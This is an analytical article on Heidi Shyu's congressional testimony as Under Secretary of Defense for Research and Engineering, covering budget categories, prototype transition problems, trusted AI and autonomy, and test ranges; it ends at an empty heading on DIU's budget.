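# Heidi Shyu's testimony to Congress on defense technology and military AI, 2021–2024

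## Shyu's office, the committees and the defense budget terms

Heidi Shyu is an American engineer who was Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering from 2021 to 2025, under President Biden. The under secretary is the Pentagon's chief technology officer and oversees its research, prototyping and developmental testing (checking a system against its design while engineers are still building it). While in office, Shyu testified several times before the armed services committees of Congress about the Pentagon's work on AI, autonomous systems, hypersonic missiles, microchips and other technologies. Much of the discussion concerned why so many military technologies work as prototypes but never reach the troops.

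Shyu came to the United States from Taiwan at the age of eleven, and studied mathematics in Canada and engineering at UCLA. *Heidi Shyu Marching to Confirmation as DOD Technology Chief* (Thomas, 2021) describes her subsequent work at Hughes Aircraft, Litton and Grumman, and then in several management jobs at Raytheon, where her work included unmanned combat vehicles and the Joint Strike Fighter. She joined the Army's acquisition office in 2010 and led it from 2011 until January 2016, at first in an acting capacity. She then consulted and served on company boards until the Senate confirmed her, as Thropp (2021) reported in *Senate Confirms Heidi Shyu as DOD's Under Secretary for Research and Engineering*. She has been consulting again since 2025. A CV published by the Italian rocket maker Avio (2026) lists advisory posts with General Atomics, the quantum-computing company Xanadu and several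 smaller firms.

### The office

Until 2018, one under secretary, for acquisition, technology and logistics, oversaw both research and buying. Legislators thought the caution appropriate for large purchases was stifling risky research. They used the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2017, the yearly law in which Congress sets defense policy, to replace the post on 1 February 2018 with an under secretary for research and engineering and another for acquisition and sustainment.

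According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), officials had previously held the research title from 1977 to 1986, and the Senate Armed Services Committee credited them with the technology drive that put the United States ahead of the Soviet Union. The House and Senate negotiators on the 2017 act wanted a successor who would take risks and "have the latitude to fail, as appropriate."

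The Obama administration objected to the split, warning, as the Congressional Research Service later noted, of "dysfunctional partitions" between the people who develop equipment and the people who buy and maintain it. The objection was serious because the valley of death, the gap in which a working prototype fails to become something a military service buys, lies roughly where Congress made the split. The negotiators answered that "effective leadership and management" could deal with the problem, which was more a hope than a mechanism. It was not clear that this had happened under Michael Griffin, the first person to hold the new post. At Shyu's confirmation hearing, Jack Reed, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, spoke of strained relations with the acquisition office and the military services during the previous administration. He told Shyu that overcoming the valley of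 death was perhaps the most important part of the job (*Hearing to Consider the Nomination of Frank Kendall III*, 2021).

Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the under secretary serves as chief technology officer, advises the Secretary of Defense on research and engineering, and sets policy for and supervises all defense research, experimentation, developmental testing and "appropriate" prototyping. On these matters the under secretary ranks third in the Pentagon, after the Secretary and the Deputy Secretary. On other matters the civilian heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force also rank above the under secretary.

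The office has somewhat less power than its rank suggests. The under secretary can fund prototypes and experiment with them, but the services draw up their own spending plans, and a Pentagon directive has the under secretary advise the acquisition counterpart on production decisions. As the Army's acquisition chief, Shyu had overseen both research and procurement, but as under secretary she oversaw only research. The remedies she gave legislators for getting technology into the field faster therefore usually needed somebody else's money or consent. Congress slightly widened the office's reach in the act for fiscal year 2022 by making the under secretary chief technical adviser to the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the panel of senior officers that reviews what equipment the forces need.

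Several organizations answered to the office when Shyu arrived. The best known is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for high-risk research. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) brings commercial technology companies into defense work, and its budget was disputed at the 2022 hearings. The Test Resource Management Center looks after the test ranges. Shyu (2022), in *Statement of Honorable Heidi Shyu*, also listed the Missile Defense Agency and the Space Development Agency. The Office of Strategic Capital, which tries to draw private investment into technologies the military needs, came later. The Secretary of Defense set it up in December 2022, as Shyu (2024) recounted in *Outpacing China*.

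### Who was responsible for AI

Shyu was never the only Pentagon official responsible for AI. In written answers to the Senate committee in 2021, before her confirmation hearing, she said that her future office matured AI technology and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center fielded it. The Pentagon had set up the center in 2018 under its chief information officer to move AI into operational use and coordinate AI projects worth more than $15 million a year.

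The arrangement ended a few months into Shyu's tenure. In December 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), whose office would succeed the center. The office opened on 1 February 2022. Its head reported directly to Hicks, not through Shyu, under the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022).

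Hicks divided responsibility for AI between the two officials in a companion memorandum of the same day, the Department of Defense's *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022). Shyu would lead AI policy from basic research through "advanced component and developmental prototyping," while the CDAO would lead the adoption of AI from operational prototyping onward. The CDAO would also lead policy on responsible AI and on AI assurance (showing that a system meets its users' needs and is reliable), in collaboration with Shyu's office and the Pentagon's operational testers, who test systems in realistic use.

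This boundary runs between two kinds of prototype, so an AI project on its way to the troops had to change hands at the stage where technologies tend to get stuck. It also divided responsibility for related subjects. One of Shyu's research priorities was "trusted AI and autonomy," the Pentagon's name for AI and self-directing systems that operators can rely on, but the CDAO was mainly responsible for the rules for deciding whether to trust a finished system. The CDAO's later charter, the Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), confirmed this by assigning that officer to apply the Pentagon's AI ethical principles and develop methods for testing AI. If Shyu had little to say to Congress about AI ethics or about AI already in service, this division of labor may explain it as well as a lack of interest would.

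The boundary between Shyu's old office and the CDAO ended in August 2025, when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The move gave Shyu's successors a control over military AI that she never had. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) describes it as an effective demotion for the AI officer, and Jack Shanahan, the first director of the old AI center, thought it would signal to the force that AI was not a priority. Supporters expected it to create a single line of command from laboratory to battlefield. DIU's place in the department also changed. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024, Congress had DIU's director report directly to the Secretary of Defense. In January 2026 the Secretary put DIU back under the supervision of the research under secretary,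 according to an updated Congressional Research Service primer.

### The budget terms

Shyu and the legislators talked in a budget shorthand that they seldom stopped to explain. The Pentagon sorts its research money into numbered categories according to how close the work is to a finished product, and four of them come up in the testimony:

| Category | Official name | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
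| 6.1 | Basic research | Scientific study with no particular product in view |
| 6.2 | Applied research | Work toward a known kind of military need |
| 6.3 | Advanced technology development | Building components and demonstrating that they work |
| 6.4 | Advanced component development and prototypes | Prototypes that engineers test in something like real conditions |

Categories 6.1 to 6.3 make up the science and technology budget. For fiscal year 2023, the administration asked for $130 billion for research, development and testing, according to the trade article *Congress Alarmed Over Innovation*. About an eighth of that, $16.5 billion, was for science and technology, and $2.4 billion was for basic research. Category 6.4 is outside the science and technology budget but within Shyu's remit, since the AI work that Hicks left with her corresponds closely to 6.1 through 6.4.

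A successful prototype still needs a military service to buy it, which in practice means making it a program of record, an acquisition program with its own approved line in the defense budget. Without that line, the prototype may get a contract for a few units or another round of experiments, but no steady funding to produce it in quantity, train people on it and keep it running.

To get a line, the program has to be in the service's program objective memorandum (POM), the multi-year spending plan that each service draws up about two years before it can spend the money. Fiscal year 2024 began in October 2023. President Biden sent Congress the budget request for it that March, and the planning had begun well before then. A company that showed the Army an excellent drone in the summer of 2023 was too late for that request. Shyu's 2021 account of the valley of death began with this delay. The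 POM is part of a larger process called planning, programming, budgeting and execution (PPBE), which dates from the 1960s and which Reed called a model for the industrial age.

Military construction is a separate account that pays for buildings. Laboratories and test ranges depend on it because research funds do not normally pay for major new buildings. A laboratory can have plenty of 6.2 money but no funding to replace its roof. Shyu told senators in 2022 that construction budgets had been roughly flat for a decade and that the laboratories and test sites had deteriorated as a result.

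### The hearings and the kinds of testimony

The Senate and House armed services committees write the yearly authorization act, through which they can create offices, change reporting lines and authorize sums. The Senate committee also examines nominees. Separate appropriations committees provide the money. Each armed services committee leaves much of the detailed work on technology to a subcommittee. The House Armed Services Committee's *Reviewing Department of Defense Science and Technology Strategy, Policy, and Programs* (2023) is the transcript of the May 2022 hearing, when the House subcommittee was called the subcommittee on cyber, innovative technologies and information systems. By the March 2023 hearing in the committee's *Science, Technology, and Innovation at the Department of Defense* (2024), the subcommittee had become the subcommittee on cyber, information technologies and innovation,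 or CITI.

Shyu testified in public at least five times:

| Date | Committee | Subject | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2021 | Senate Armed Services Committee, full committee | Nominations to three Pentagon posts | Shyu, Frank Kendall, Susanna Blume |
| 6 April 2022 | Senate subcommittee on emerging threats and capabilities | Accelerating innovation for the warfighter | Shyu, with the directors of DARPA and DIU |
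| 12 May 2022 | House Armed Services Committee, the later CITI subcommittee | Science and technology strategy, policy and programs for fiscal year 2023 | Shyu, with research officials from the Army, Navy and Air Force |
| 23 March 2023 | House Armed Services Committee, CITI subcommittee | Science, technology and innovation at the Department of Defense | Shyu and William LaPlante, the acquisition under secretary |
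| 15 February 2024 | House Armed Services Committee, full committee | Outpacing China and expediting innovation | Shyu, LaPlante and Doug Beck, the director of DIU |

AI was not the announced subject of any of the five hearings. It came up in hearings on nominations, budgets or the speed of innovation, where each member had five minutes to ask about all of the office's work. Both House subcommittee hearings also continued in closed session, with people from DARPA and the services, so a program missing from the public transcript may have been discussed at length there.

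Shyu's statements on the record vary in how well they show what she herself thought. The prepared statements are the longest and most careful texts but probably the least personal, because a serving official submits them on behalf of the administration. In *Statement of the Honorable Heidi Shyu*, Shyu (2023) defends the President's budget request for fiscal year 2024 area by area, as expected of a serving official. Such a statement is good evidence of Pentagon policy and of which programs the department wanted Congress to notice, but poor evidence that Shyu would have chosen the same programs if the choice had been hers alone. The short opening remarks at a hearing mostly summarize the same text.

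When Shyu gave her written answers in 2021, she was still a private citizen with no budget to defend. The committee's written questions, known as advance policy questions, covered matters that no senator raised aloud. Thomas noticed that basic research and research security came up only in the written answers. But Shyu was also a nominee seeking votes, and she typically promised to look into something "if confirmed."

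Shyu's spoken answers come closest to her own thinking, especially where a question was awkward or very specific and she went beyond the prepared text. But she was under the authority of the Secretary of Defense and could hardly disown the President's budget in public, and a witness risks nothing by agreeing with a chairman. When Reed suggested in 2021 that the budgeting system was out of date, Shyu's agreement by itself is weak evidence. Her explanation of how the two-year POM shuts out new technology is better evidence, because she had spent years buying equipment for the Army.

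## The 2021 confirmation: why prototypes stall and what trusted AI requires

During her confirmation, Shyu gave senators three reasons why prototypes stall in the "valley of death". At the hearing on 25 May 2021, she said that the military services have to plan their purchases about two years ahead, and that managers of weapons programs hurt their careers if they take risks. In her written answers, she said that some prototypes are immature or meet no need that any service has stated.

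Thomas described the reception as warm. James Inhofe, the committee's senior Republican, told Shyu that the previous Saturday had been "Heidi Shyu Appreciation Day" in McAlester, Oklahoma. Hardly anyone pressed her on whether her remedies would work, so the best check on them is often what the other two nominees said. Frank Kendall was nominated to be Secretary of the Air Force, and Susanna Blume to direct Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE), the Pentagon office that independently estimates what weapons will cost and reviews the services' spending plans.

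### Money planned two years ahead

Reed asked Shyu how she would reform the Pentagon's budgeting process. She began with the two-year POM, which she thought especially awkward because small companies develop so much of the new technology.

If a company had proved a new navigation program for drones on the day of the hearing and the Army had put it into the plan at once, the money would still have arrived around May 2023, when the product was two years old. To have the money ready in May 2021, an Army planner would have had to include the program in May 2019, before it worked, and guess correctly when it would. Planners can make that sort of forecast for a ship, which takes years to build anyway, but it is much harder for software from a company they have never heard of.

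The wait is also harder on a small company than on a large contractor with other work. Shyu told Senator Richard Blumenthal about a six-person company whose device generated electricity from any type of fuel. The company was struggling to learn whom to talk to in the Pentagon, which she called "a giant fortress" whose door such companies could not find. Even after finding the right contact, a company like that has to stay in business for two more years.

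At the hearing, Shyu promised only to work with the services on the delay and come back to Congress with ideas. In her written answers, she proposed a flexible fund in budget category 6.4, which covers prototypes. The department would not have to assign the money to a named project years beforehand, so it could spend it on a technology that had just proved itself. Once in office, she promoted a related idea, the Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve, for joint experiments.

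A 6.4 fund would probably help with only part of the problem. It could keep engineers working on a prototype while a service added the purchase to its plan. It would not pay for production, and planning would take just as long. Congress would also have to approve the money before anyone could say exactly what it would buy.

Blume agreed that the budget process was not necessarily agile enough for the pace of technology, but she was the only nominee to defend it. She told Reed that the process was comprehensive, inclusive and transparent within the department. She wanted to adjust it, partly through changes the Pentagon could make alone and partly with Congress. Her defense has merit because a plan that covers everything makes the drone software compete with ammunition, pilot training and spare parts, and somebody has to say what the service will give up. Money outside the plan avoids that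 comparison, so it is fast, but it can also go to things that no service will later pay to keep.

Senator Mike Rounds had a similar concern. He said that when a supply system is too slow, the government creates a new office to get around it and leaves the old system in place. He wanted the existing system to work well enough that nobody needed to bypass it. He asked Shyu whose job it was to overhaul it. She said it was the job of the Pentagon's senior leaders, and named the research and acquisition offices, the operational testers, CAPE and all the service secretaries. Rounds got each of the three nominees to agree that this included them. Her answer fairly described how the Pentagon divides authority, but a responsibility shared so widely is hard to enforce.

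### Managers who cannot afford a risk

Senator Deb Fischer said that Congress could create offices but could not legislate a culture, and that earlier witnesses had described the Pentagon's workforce as risk-averse. Shyu agreed and attributed this to how the department evaluates people. She said technologists are supposed to push the limits of what is possible, but a program manager's career depends on performance, cost and schedule, and could suffer if new technology delayed the program or raised its cost. When Fischer asked what then happened to innovation, Shyu replied, "Well, that is the problem."

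This explanation is persuasive because it does not require anyone to be lazy or stupid. A manager who accepts a promising sensor and then misses a deadline has to explain why, but loses nothing by turning it down if the program arrives on time with the old one.

Shyu proposed testing technology outside the laboratory, in a setting like the one where troops would use it, so that managers would feel more comfortable adopting it. Fischer had asked whether the department should tolerate more risk, and Shyu had said "absolutely," but her proposal would reduce the risk of adopting new technology without changing managers' incentives to take risks. She did not suggest rewarding managers for sensible risks that failed, or giving programs extra time and money for new components, perhaps because she thought those changes were the acquisition under secretary's responsibility. Realistic tests also depend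 on good test ranges, whose condition was discussed at the 2022 hearings.

### Prototypes that nobody asked for

In her written answers, Shyu puts some of the blame for stalled prototypes on the technology. A prototype may be too immature to buy, or it may work well but not meet any service's stated need. Faster budgeting would not help in either case, and arguably should not. A two-year wait delays good products, but it also gives a service time to discover that it does not want a product before buying it.

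The remedy here was to give prototypes to users early and redesign them based on their feedback. Shyu's example was Roboteam, a small Tel Aviv robotics company she knew from experience, which had produced three generations of prototypes in one year. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked again about Israel, Shyu described the process. A user asks a company for, say, an unmanned ground vehicle that can enter a long tunnel. The company builds a prototype in four months, the user tries it and reports what is wrong, and the company changes the design.

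The example shows the value of user feedback, but the user brought the company a problem before there was any prototype. An American start-up with a clever device and no customer is in a different position. Shyu noted that Israel was much smaller and more agile. A small ground robot is also far easier to rebuild three times a year than an aircraft or a communications network, and the story ends with a better design rather than a large order.

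Shyu told Senator Jeanne Shaheen a success story that also began with a known problem. Shaheen had asked about the Small Business Innovation Research program (SBIR), on which the Pentagon spent about $2 billion a year, together with a sister program. Companies often fail to get from SBIR's first phase to its second. Shyu recalled that a large defense contractor's business unit met with 23 small companies and drew up a list of hard technical problems for them to try to solve. The contractor then helped one of the companies through both phases and into a program of record. Shyu wanted to encourage more of this, and she pleaded with the committee to renew SBIR before it expired in 2022.

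The model gives a small company someone who knows how to get access to the Pentagon. But it depends on a large contractor wanting the help, and that contractor may have a competing product. Senator Rick Scott asked whether there would be pressure to stay with existing companies because of their relationships and their "great lobbyists." Shyu answered that the Pentagon should compare the new product with the old on cost and performance. That is how the choice should be made, but her answer did not cover how to withstand the pressure.

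Sometimes the military can buy a product that is already for sale. Shyu mentioned that the Army was buying small folding drones, about 6,000, she thought, from the American company Skydio. Skydio already sold the drone commercially, so the Army did not have to pay for a new design.

Transition rates for 2021 suggest that projects stall more often in some places than in others. The rate was about 80 percent for prototypes and 35 to 43 percent for the Defense Innovation Unit. These rates depend heavily on what counts as a transition, since an order for a few units may count as much as a program of record. At the hearing, Shyu did not say how many prototypes each of her three obstacles had stopped, so it is hard to tell which remedy should have come first.

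At a hearing in October 2021, an Air Force nominee received almost the same instruction to overcome the valley of death that Reed had given Shyu in May (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2021).

### The 70/30 proposal

In *Honorable Heidi Shyu Opening Statement for Senate Confirmation Hearing*, Shyu said that sustainment (keeping equipment running) accounts for 70 percent of a weapon system's total cost, and development and procurement for 30 percent. She proposed that the Pentagon "strive to flip this ratio" and invest more in developing new technologies than in sustaining old systems. Artificial intelligence came first in her list of what to fund, followed by hypersonics and synthetic biology.

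As Reed made clear when he restated the figure, the 70 percent is a share of what a system costs over its whole life, not a share of this year's budget that can be moved elsewhere. For example, an aircraft fleet might cost $3 billion to develop and buy and $7 billion to keep flying for thirty years, which puts sustainment at about $233 million a year. If the Air Force spent that money on AI instead, it would ground the aircraft without flipping the ratio.

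To reverse the ratio without paying more to develop and buy the fleet, the Air Force would have to cut lifetime sustainment by more than 80 percent, from $7 billion to about $1.3 billion. It could instead reach 70/30 by leaving sustainment alone and paying over $16 billion for the same aircraft, but that would not modernize the fleet. The ratio is also a poor target because sustainment's share grows the longer a good aircraft stays in service, so a high share can mean the military got its money's worth.

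Kendall gave the more useful answer when Reed asked how to control sustainment costs. He recommended investing early in a program in features that make the system cheaper to sustain. He said early design decisions determine much of the later cost, but people cut those features when money gets tight at the start. Reed asked whether sustainment should be one of the critical factors in developing a new system, and Kendall agreed. Under this approach, the share changes slowly, one new design at a time, and the Pentagon may have to spend more at first.

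Some of Shyu's other ideas fit Kendall's answer well. She wanted lighter materials and smaller engines, which should reduce fuel use and make equipment easier to move. When Senator Angus King argued that the military should buy the intellectual property in its equipment so that it could print its own parts, Shyu agreed and added that programs should use modular designs with standard interfaces. Another company can then make a compatible replacement if the original part is unavailable. These measures can reduce sustainment costs, but none of them comes close to reversing 70/30 by itself.

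The quick way to free money is to retire old systems. Reed called such retirements among the most contentious issues before Congress, and senators later in the hearing defended particular aircraft programs, though nobody asked Shyu which systems she would give up. Senator Mark Kelly wanted to keep the entire fleet of A-10 attack aircraft, and Senator Tammy Duckworth did not want the Air National Guard to lose C-130 transport planes without replacements. Blumenthal said he was impressed by the plan to flip the percentages, but a few minutes later he asked Kendall to protect an upgrade to the C-130's propellers.

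The 70/30 slogan was an effective way to argue for spending more on new technology, but it was confused as a budget proposal. Nextgov's *Software and startups top priorities for DOD tech chief pick* (2021) reported it as a central part of her program. Fortunately, her more practical ideas did not depend on it.

### Software that expires

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand cited Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who had told the committee that the Pentagon should think of software as a consumable, not a weapon system. She said programs were obsolete before they reached the troops. Shyu and Blume both agreed. Shyu said that all the weapons contained software and that the Pentagon needed to develop and test it continuously.

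A consumable is something an organization expects to use up and replace, like fuel. The Pentagon buys a ship once and maintains it for decades. If it buys software the same way, it gets a finished version, checks it and keeps using it while everyone else adopts newer ones. Treating software as a consumable would mean continually paying for new versions, with no final one. That is hard to fit into a process that requires a service to describe two years in advance what it wants to buy.

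In a written answer that Nextgov quoted, Shyu also called for "an open architecture that isolates the software from the hardware," followed by rapid testing with users. Separating the two lets engineers replace a vehicle's navigation program without redesigning the vehicle. Otherwise, even a small update may mean testing the whole vehicle again.

### China, trusted AI and how to test it

AI came up only briefly at the hearing. In his opening remarks, Inhofe cited a warning from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence that unless the United States changed course, China would dominate it as soon as 2025. He later asked Shyu in which emerging technologies the United States was behind, or falling behind, China and Russia. She replied that China's rapid advance had been "a huge concern," especially in hypersonics, space, AI and microelectronics. She thought the United States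 could "once again become a leader" if it concentrated on disruptive technologies and if Congress protected the research budget.

The words "once again" imply that the United States had already lost its lead in these areas. That was a large claim to make about AI. Shyu gave no evidence for it and did not say which kind of AI she meant, and Inhofe did not ask. A nominee for a research post has a strong incentive to tell a worried senator that the research needs money, so the exchange is weak evidence about the state of Chinese AI, though it shows how Shyu made the case for funding.

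In her written answers, which went further into what the Pentagon needed, Shyu made trusted AI and autonomy a priority, and she kept to it after the Senate confirmed her. According to Defense Daily's *Shyu Details Top Technology Priorities*, trusted AI and quantum computing were among the areas where the new under secretary most wanted to draw on commercial innovation.

She wrote that the Pentagon's testing processes were not yet structured for autonomous systems that use AI. This was probably her most important statement about AI in the confirmation. In a conventional test, engineers check a fixed design against a list of required results. For example, they can fire a missile at several distances and measure how far it misses. An autonomous vehicle chooses its own actions in situations too varied to list beforehand, and its behavior may change whenever engineers retrain the software. A good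 test result is therefore limited evidence of how the vehicle will perform on another course or after retraining.

Her answers to Fischer and Gillibrand make the gap look worse. Shyu hoped to win over cautious program managers with results from realistic tests, but the department was not set up to produce reliable results for autonomous systems. A manager with a deadline would have good reason to choose a system that the testers understood. And if the software changes continuously, as Shyu wanted, testers have to keep repeating work for which they do not yet have a settled method. AI therefore faced a lack of reliable testing in addition to the usual valley of death. Shyu's future office would be only partly responsible for solving that problem, since another Pentagon organization was responsible for fielding AI.

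The committee sent Shyu 171 written questions, none of them about AI safety or policy on autonomous weapons. The Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript shows that no senator raised either subject in the hearing, and the word "autonomous" never appears in it. Twenty-two senators asked questions that morning, many of them about where the Air Force would base its aircraft and which ones it would retire. Senator Marsha Blackburn asked Kendall, not Shyu, about the role of the MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted drone, in competition with other great powers.

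## The 2022 hearings: technology priorities, test ranges and the Defense Innovation Unit

Shyu testified before Congress again in the spring of 2022, this time to defend a budget. At the Senate hearing in April, she testified alongside Stefanie Tompkins, the director of DARPA, and Michael Brown, the director of DIU. By the House hearing in May, Brown had announced that he would leave, and several House members suspected that the Pentagon had neglected DIU.

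### Fourteen priorities, later cut to six

Shyu inherited a list of 11 Pentagon technology priorities from the previous administration and meant to shorten it. But she concluded that everything on it was vital to deterring China and that it left out other important areas, according to Defense One's *Pentagon's Top Science Official Adds to Tech-Breakthrough Wishlist* (2021), based on an interview that October. In January 2022 she told reporters that she had "sort of failed" to reduce the list and had "ballooned" it instead, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI, Networks, Hypersonics Are the Pentagon's Top Research Priorities*.

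Her new list came out on 1 February in a memo, the Department of Defense's *USD(R&E) Technology Vision for an Era of Competition* (2022). It has 14 "critical technology areas," which Shyu grouped by how the Pentagon should go about getting the technology:

| Group | Areas | The Pentagon's task |
|---|---|---|
| Seed areas | Biotechnology, quantum science, future wireless networks, advanced materials | Support early research |
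| Adoption areas | Trusted AI and autonomy, integrated networks, microelectronics, space, renewable energy, advanced computing and software, human-machine interfaces | Adopt what companies are already developing |
| Defense-specific areas | Directed energy (such as lasers), hypersonics, integrated sensing and cyber | Lead the development itself |

The grouping makes sense because hypersonic missiles have no commercial market, so the Pentagon has to pay for their development, but it would waste money duplicating the commercial chip industry. However, Shyu did not rank the 14 areas or explain what the Pentagon would do less of.

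Emil Michael, who later held Shyu's post, made much the same complaint to the Senate Armed Services Committee in May 2026. According to the War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), he called the 14 areas a "laundry list" that had diluted resources and slowed progress. Michael had cut the list to six: AI, biomanufacturing, contested logistics (supplying forces under attack), quantum technology, directed energy and hypersonics.

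The official names of the six are in alphabetical order, so AI's place at the top means little. Better evidence of AI's importance is that 1.4 million of the department's 3 million people had used its new generative AI platform, and that Michael had signed agreements to put leading companies' models on classified networks. The cut is smaller than it sounds, because he said space and microelectronics were still priorities and would still get money.

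### What trusted AI was for

Shyu explained her interest in AI most clearly in the October 2021 interview. She said industry was already spending billions of dollars on machine learning and autonomy, so she wanted to "converge on" versions of both that the military could trust. ExecutiveGov's *Heidi Shyu Highlights DOD's Need for Trusted AI, Machine Learning* describes the purpose as building "affordable, attributable, survivable unmanned platforms." "Attributable" is almost certainly a slip for "attritable," military jargon for equipment cheap enough to lose in combat. Presumably she thought cheap drones needed trusted autonomy because large numbers of them would be of limited use if each needed its own pilot and a radio link the enemy could jam.

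In her written statement for the April hearing, *Accelerating Innovation for the Warfighter*, Shyu (2022) listed trusted AI and autonomy without saying what it was for. She instead gave updates on 5G, biotechnology, microelectronics and hypersonics.

Shyu gave more detail in her February memo, where she defined autonomy as expanding what robots can do while limiting the need for human interaction. She called trusted AI and trusted autonomous systems "imperative to dominate future conflicts" and wrote that the Pentagon would focus on "evidence-based AI-assurance" and on making AI effective in operations.

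For a drone that identifies enemy vehicles, such evidence might include how often it mistakes a bus for a tank, how much worse it does in fog, and whether an enemy can fool it. According to an article published by Joint Base San Antonio, the areas Shyu mentioned included trusted AI and autonomy that is "resilient to spoofing," or hard to deceive with false signals. In the memo, she did not say how much evidence would be enough or who would decide. The CDAO's office, which led work on AI assurance, opened on the day of the memo.

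Classifying trusted AI as a technology to adopt from industry was slightly awkward. Brown told senators that 11 of the 14 areas were commercial, all except the three defense-specific ones, which is a good reason to buy AI rather than reinvent it. But a company selling to the public has little reason to test its product against an enemy army, so the Pentagon may not be able to buy the evidence it would need to trust the AI.

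At the Senate hearing, Senator Joni Ernst, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked what Silicon Valley and small businesses could supply if the Pentagon needed prototypes immediately. Shyu praised a commercial cargo drone from Elroy Air that could carry 300 pounds for 300 miles, and said the government could simply buy it. She did not mention what testing it would need first. When Ernst asked how fast the Pentagon could get new technology to the troops, Brown said DIU's quickest software project had taken just under a year from concept to use, and that testing had determined how long it took. He did not want to compromise on testing because mistakes had "big consequences."

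### The questions about AI

Mark Kelly, the chairman of the Senate subcommittee, named AI and autonomy among the technologies he wanted to examine, but the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense's Posture for Support* (2022) shows that senators asked little about either. When Senator Rick Scott asked how many projects each witness's organization worked on, Tompkins said that DARPA had about 250 active programs, and Brown said that DIU had 75 projects underway. Shyu could not give a total because her office covered the whole department, but she said that "just within AI alone there are more than 700 programs."

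Scott then asked her to find out how many people worked for her. Nobody followed up on the 700 programs by asking what they did, how many overlapped or how many had reached the troops.

Kelly asked how the Pentagon would attract and keep people who could develop and deploy AI. Shyu described SMART, a program that pays for students' science and engineering degrees in return for a period of work in a defense laboratory. She said it had funded 416 scholars the previous year, nearly half of them in computer science, software or AI, and that 70 percent of its scholars stayed after the required period. In her written statement, however, the 416 were people who had started work at the laboratories that year. The difference matters because a new scholarship recipient may not start work for several years.

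Brown said that the bigger problem was hiring. DIU had found a Rhodes Scholar with a Stanford doctorate in computer science who would work for a government salary, but it took seven months to hire the candidate. Tompkins replied that DARPA, which has special hiring powers from Congress, could typically hire someone within a week. Shyu thought pay was also a serious obstacle, since companies offered two or three times as much. But Brown's candidate had already accepted the lower salary, and Tompkins's answer suggests that Congress could prevent much of the delay by extending DARPA's powers to other offices. Kelly offered to help find out why the hire had taken seven months.

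In the House, Representative Seth Moulton asked whether the Pentagon was spending enough on "cyber, biosecurity, autonomous systems, space capability, and other emerging technologies." Shyu said the department was spending "a fair bit" on cyber, some of it classified, and offered to follow up on other work. She did not address autonomous systems, and Moulton did not ask again.

### Laboratories and test ranges

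The realistic tests that Shyu had recommended in 2021 require good facilities. She wrote in her April statement that the Pentagon's existing facilities still worked well for testing "legacy hardware," but that the department had to "anticipate and fund" new test environments for emerging technologies. The laboratories and ranges also needed continual repairs, which raised "significant concerns" about their reliability and long-term viability.

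James Langevin, the chairman of the House subcommittee, said the backlog of laboratory investment exceeded $5.7 billion and called it shocking. When he asked what the witnesses would do with a larger science and technology budget, Shyu said that her "number one priority" would be construction money for laboratories and test sites. She gave the example of a Navy laboratory for electromagnetic and cyber countermeasures, which needed about $500 million to modernize so that it could evaluate new threats and take on more classified projects.

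These are large sums compared with what the laboratories had been getting. Shyu wrote that the department had spent about $890 million on construction, maintenance and repair over the previous decade, from various sources that Congress had provided. At that rate, it would take 64 years to clear the backlog, even if nothing else wore out. The Navy laboratory alone would cost more than half of what the department had spent in that decade.

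The service officials at the House hearing gave two reasons why it was hard to do better. Paul Mann of the Navy said that "competing with the infrastructure requirements across the entire landscape is always challenging." Nextgov's *Defense Officials Emphasize Lab Modernization, Acquisition Reform Among Budget Priorities* interpreted this as competition with private firms and other agencies, but in the House Armed Services Committee's transcript Mann seems to be talking about the Navy's other infrastructure. A new laboratory has to compete with piers, runways and barracks. Postponing a pier may leave a ship with nowhere to dock, but scientists can keep working in an old laboratory, and the slower research or loss of staff appears years later.

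William Nelson of the Army told the subcommittee that Congress had given the services special ways to pay for laboratory construction but had capped project costs, and that some of the more difficult projects exceeded the cap. He asked for a modest increase in the cap. This request was more practical than Shyu's because it would let the services start larger projects without waiting to win a place in the main construction budget.

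Langevin was not satisfied. He had also asked why Congress had to add money to the science and technology budget every year, and he told the witnesses that "no one really answered the question." Shyu tried again, saying that demand always exceeded supply and that her office covered many fields. That explains why she could use more money but not why the administration kept asking for less than Congress was willing to give. The Computing Research Association's *Department of Defense FY 2023 Request* (2022) shows the difference:

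| Category | Fiscal year 2022 | Request for 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research (6.1) | $2.76 billion | $2.38 billion | −14% |
| Applied research (6.2) | $6.91 billion | $5.79 billion | −16% |
| Advanced technology development (6.3) | $9.22 billion | $8.29 billion | −10% |

In April Shyu had told senators that the country must make a commitment to science and technology, "particularly in the basic research." The budget she was there to support would have cut basic research funding by a seventh. A possible explanation is that the Pentagon requests too little for basic research because it expects Congress to add the rest, leaving more of the request for things Congress might not add. Shyu could hardly have said so in public. Langevin then turned to the subject of China.

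No witness identified an AI or autonomy test that needed a new building or range. The statement's passage on new test environments would cover such tests, but Shyu did not mention them there, though she had raised the problem of testing autonomous systems the year before. She was more specific about hypersonics, telling reporters in January that the 2023 spending plans would greatly increase the capacity to test them.

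Tompkins talked about using AI to test other things, rather than about testing AI itself. DARPA was building simulations that could run through thousands of missions faster than real time, trying different decisions and new equipment. The results would show where to invest, and live tests with people would then feed back into the simulation. DARPA planned to hand the system to the Test Resource Management Center, under Shyu. Similar simulations might help with autonomous vehicles, but a simulation can miss unusual situations its designers didn't think of. Tompkins's plan to combine simulation with live tests was therefore sensible, but it still required usable ranges.

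### The dispute over DIU's budget

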